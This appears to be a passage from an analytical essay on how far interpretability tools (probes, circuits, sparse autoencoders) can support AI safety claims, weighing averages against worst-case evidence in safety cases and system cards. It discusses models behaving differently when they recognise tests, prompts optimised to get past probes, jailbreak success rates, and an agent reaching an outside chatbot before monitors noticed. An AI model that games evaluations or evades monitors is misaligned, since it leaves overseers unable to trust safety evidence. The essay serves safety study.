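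Extending these results to faithfulness errors is only an analogy. One could let U be how safe a model looks according to a stand-in, V how safe it is, and X the difference. The analogy fits best when a developer trains a model until a probe stops flagging it. It fits an ordinary circuit study badly, because GPT-2 isn't trained to exploit the IOI circuit's errors. The per-input error e(x) also has no sign, so we can't tell from a large value whether the stand-in makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. In addition, the tails measured for circuits were close to exponential.

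A bounded reward would rule out this kind of failure, just as total variation distance keeps any one input from dominating a faithfulness score. But a bound can hide how large the real losses are, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a trading program whose capped reward gives it no reason to avoid enormous losses. A bounded score also offers no protection against someone who selects inputs on which the stand-in fails, because the calculation for a 1-nat shift applies to errors of 0 or 1 as well.

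### How much evidence is enough?

In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind makes a strong case that modest evidence can be useful. Its main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed them that the 0% was misleading, even though they had no complete or exact account of the model. The team attributes such successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding".

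Nanda sees no realistic route to robust guarantees. "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out," he says in a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. Wiblin's introduction to the interview summarises Nanda's position as "picking up 90% of the concepts it is using 90% of the time", with other techniques filling the gaps. On this view, an average is enough when a wrong explanation does little more harm than causing a follow-up experiment to fail, or when other safeguards catch what the explanation misses.

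The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now regrets measuring progress by reconstruction error, an average measure of faithfulness, because nobody knew what a lower but non-zero error meant. It learned more from concrete tasks. For instance, it had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team also warns that such tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark of them but miss strategic deception.

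Reporting tails matters partly because models are deployed at a scale where even very rare inputs turn up regularly. A post on the OpenAI alignment blog says that unknown failures "arise only once models are exposed to the full distribution of real-world use". More capable models can also make each failure worse. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* suggests that this is why average behaviour and assessed risk can move in opposite directions. If the failure rate halves while the harm per failure rises tenfold, expected harm is five times higher.

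Percentiles are easy to report, but they come from test inputs. The OpenAI post proposes having models look for failures in real conversations instead, by analysing signs that a user was badly served. This can find kinds of failure that no test set contained, but only after they have occurred.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, starts from the worst case. Its researchers try to describe a plausible situation in which a proposed safety method would fail, and they treat one such situation as a reason to change the method. Wu and Hilton studied rare outputs at ARC partly because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common. The selection formulas above support this focus on the worst case. Attackers look for exceptions, and training reinforces those that earn a reward.

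ARC doesn't insist on formal proof and has looked for weaker arguments that might scale better. That seems wise, because the proofs become so loose for large models and demanding complete robustness can mean rejecting reasonable explanations.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because each uses the stand-in for a different purpose. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 needed only one convincing change in an average to show that the tests had missed something. Averages, however good, cannot support a claim that nothing remains to be found. The worst-case view sets the right standard for that claim, although for today's language models the available evidence comes from searching for large errors rather than from a bound on how large they can be.

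### Do explanations break on dangerous inputs?

None of the statistics for e(x) shows whether its large values fall on the inputs that matter. Suppose an explanation breaks on one input in 10,000, and one input in 100,000 is dangerous. If the two are unrelated, the explanation breaks on a dangerous input once in a billion inputs. If it breaks on every dangerous input, this happens once in 100,000 inputs, which is 10,000 times as often. The errors have the same mean, percentiles and maximum in both cases.

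There is some reason to expect large errors on the inputs that matter for safety. Attackers often write unusual text, which a replacement model may reconstruct poorly, as with the scrambled malware request. The IOI circuit was also much worse at matching GPT-2's mistakes than its correct answers, and safety teams often care most about a model's mistakes.

Other results are evidence against an overlap. The IOI circuit did worst on prompts about kisses, necklaces and basketballs. In Gurnee's experiment, the extra KL divergence caused by a sparse autoencoder was unrelated to how common the token was. A hidden trigger could also be an ordinary phrase that every stand-in reconstructs well.

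Optimisation might create an overlap between error and harm. Kwa and colleagues suggest that text optimised to exploit a reward model's errors may activate features that people would dislike, which could explain why quality falls. Someone who optimises prompts to get past a probe would likewise select inputs that are both harmful and misread.

No published study seems to have directly compared faithfulness errors on harmful and harmless inputs. A simple experiment could use harmful and harmless prompts of similar length, topic and predictability, compute e(x) on each prompt, and report the percentiles and tail means separately for each group. Adding attacker-optimised prompts would show whether selection changes the result.

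For probes, the overlap is partly built in, because a probe can miss an attack only on a harmful input. It matters which harmful inputs the probe misses, and the long prompts in the Gemini study were a clear example.

### Interpretability in safety cases and system cards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

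In November 2026 OpenAI followed with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it protects models from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers of defence: alignment training, security and isolation, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring with a response. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. The evidence the report describes comes from behavioural tests, attacks by other models, classifiers and the model's written reasoning. None of it comes from circuits or replacement models, though activation probes are the first layer of the internal monitoring in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

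Two of the published times show the difference between a bound and an observation. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is a bound on the whole system. In September, its monitors took up to 15 minutes to notice that an agent had reached an outside chatbot. This single case doesn't limit how long the next detection could take or guarantee that the monitors will detect the next incident.

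*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probes as a working part of the defences at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It adds that existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method in DeepMind's tests. This failure rate was measured on selected inputs, so it suits a misuse claim better than an average over ordinary traffic would, but an attacker who adapts to the probe could succeed more often.

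Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main conclusions in words, claiming that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The first claim is about average harm. The second is about whether the model has such a fault at all, and a failure rate over inputs can't be converted directly into confidence about that. The report lists as a limitation that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Averages are weakest for rare, severe failures of this kind.

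Interpretability is only one source of evidence in these arguments. An earlier risk report from Anthropic lists "exploratory interpretability" beside tests of evaluation awareness and sabotage to support the claim that the model could not undermine its own assessment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also considers whether training has spoiled the evidence, in a section on the risk of "Goodharting", where optimising a measure makes it stop tracking what it was meant to track. Similarly, a probe is much weaker evidence about a model that developers trained or selected using the probe's scores.

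A few incidents can outweigh good averages in safety judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, reports a number based on the model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model's awareness of being tested shaped its choices (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the table's terms, this is an exceedance probability with a stated threshold.

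It is harder to say what follows from the 43%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. The readouts themselves can also be wrong. If they flag a share s of the transcripts where awareness mattered and a share f of the others, then

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f).

With s at 80% and f at 20%, a reported 43% would mean a true share of about 38%, and a reported 32% would mean 20%. The gap between the two models would grow from 11 percentage points to 18. If the readouts were less accurate on the newer model, the gap could be partly an artefact. Researchers could help settle whether it is by publishing s and f for each model, measured on transcripts where they had induced or suppressed the awareness.

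If nobody fixes the maximum rate r before seeing the result, it is unclear what upper confidence bound on a failure rate would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which he says gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. For biological risks, he asks what higher number would have changed the decision. He still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low.
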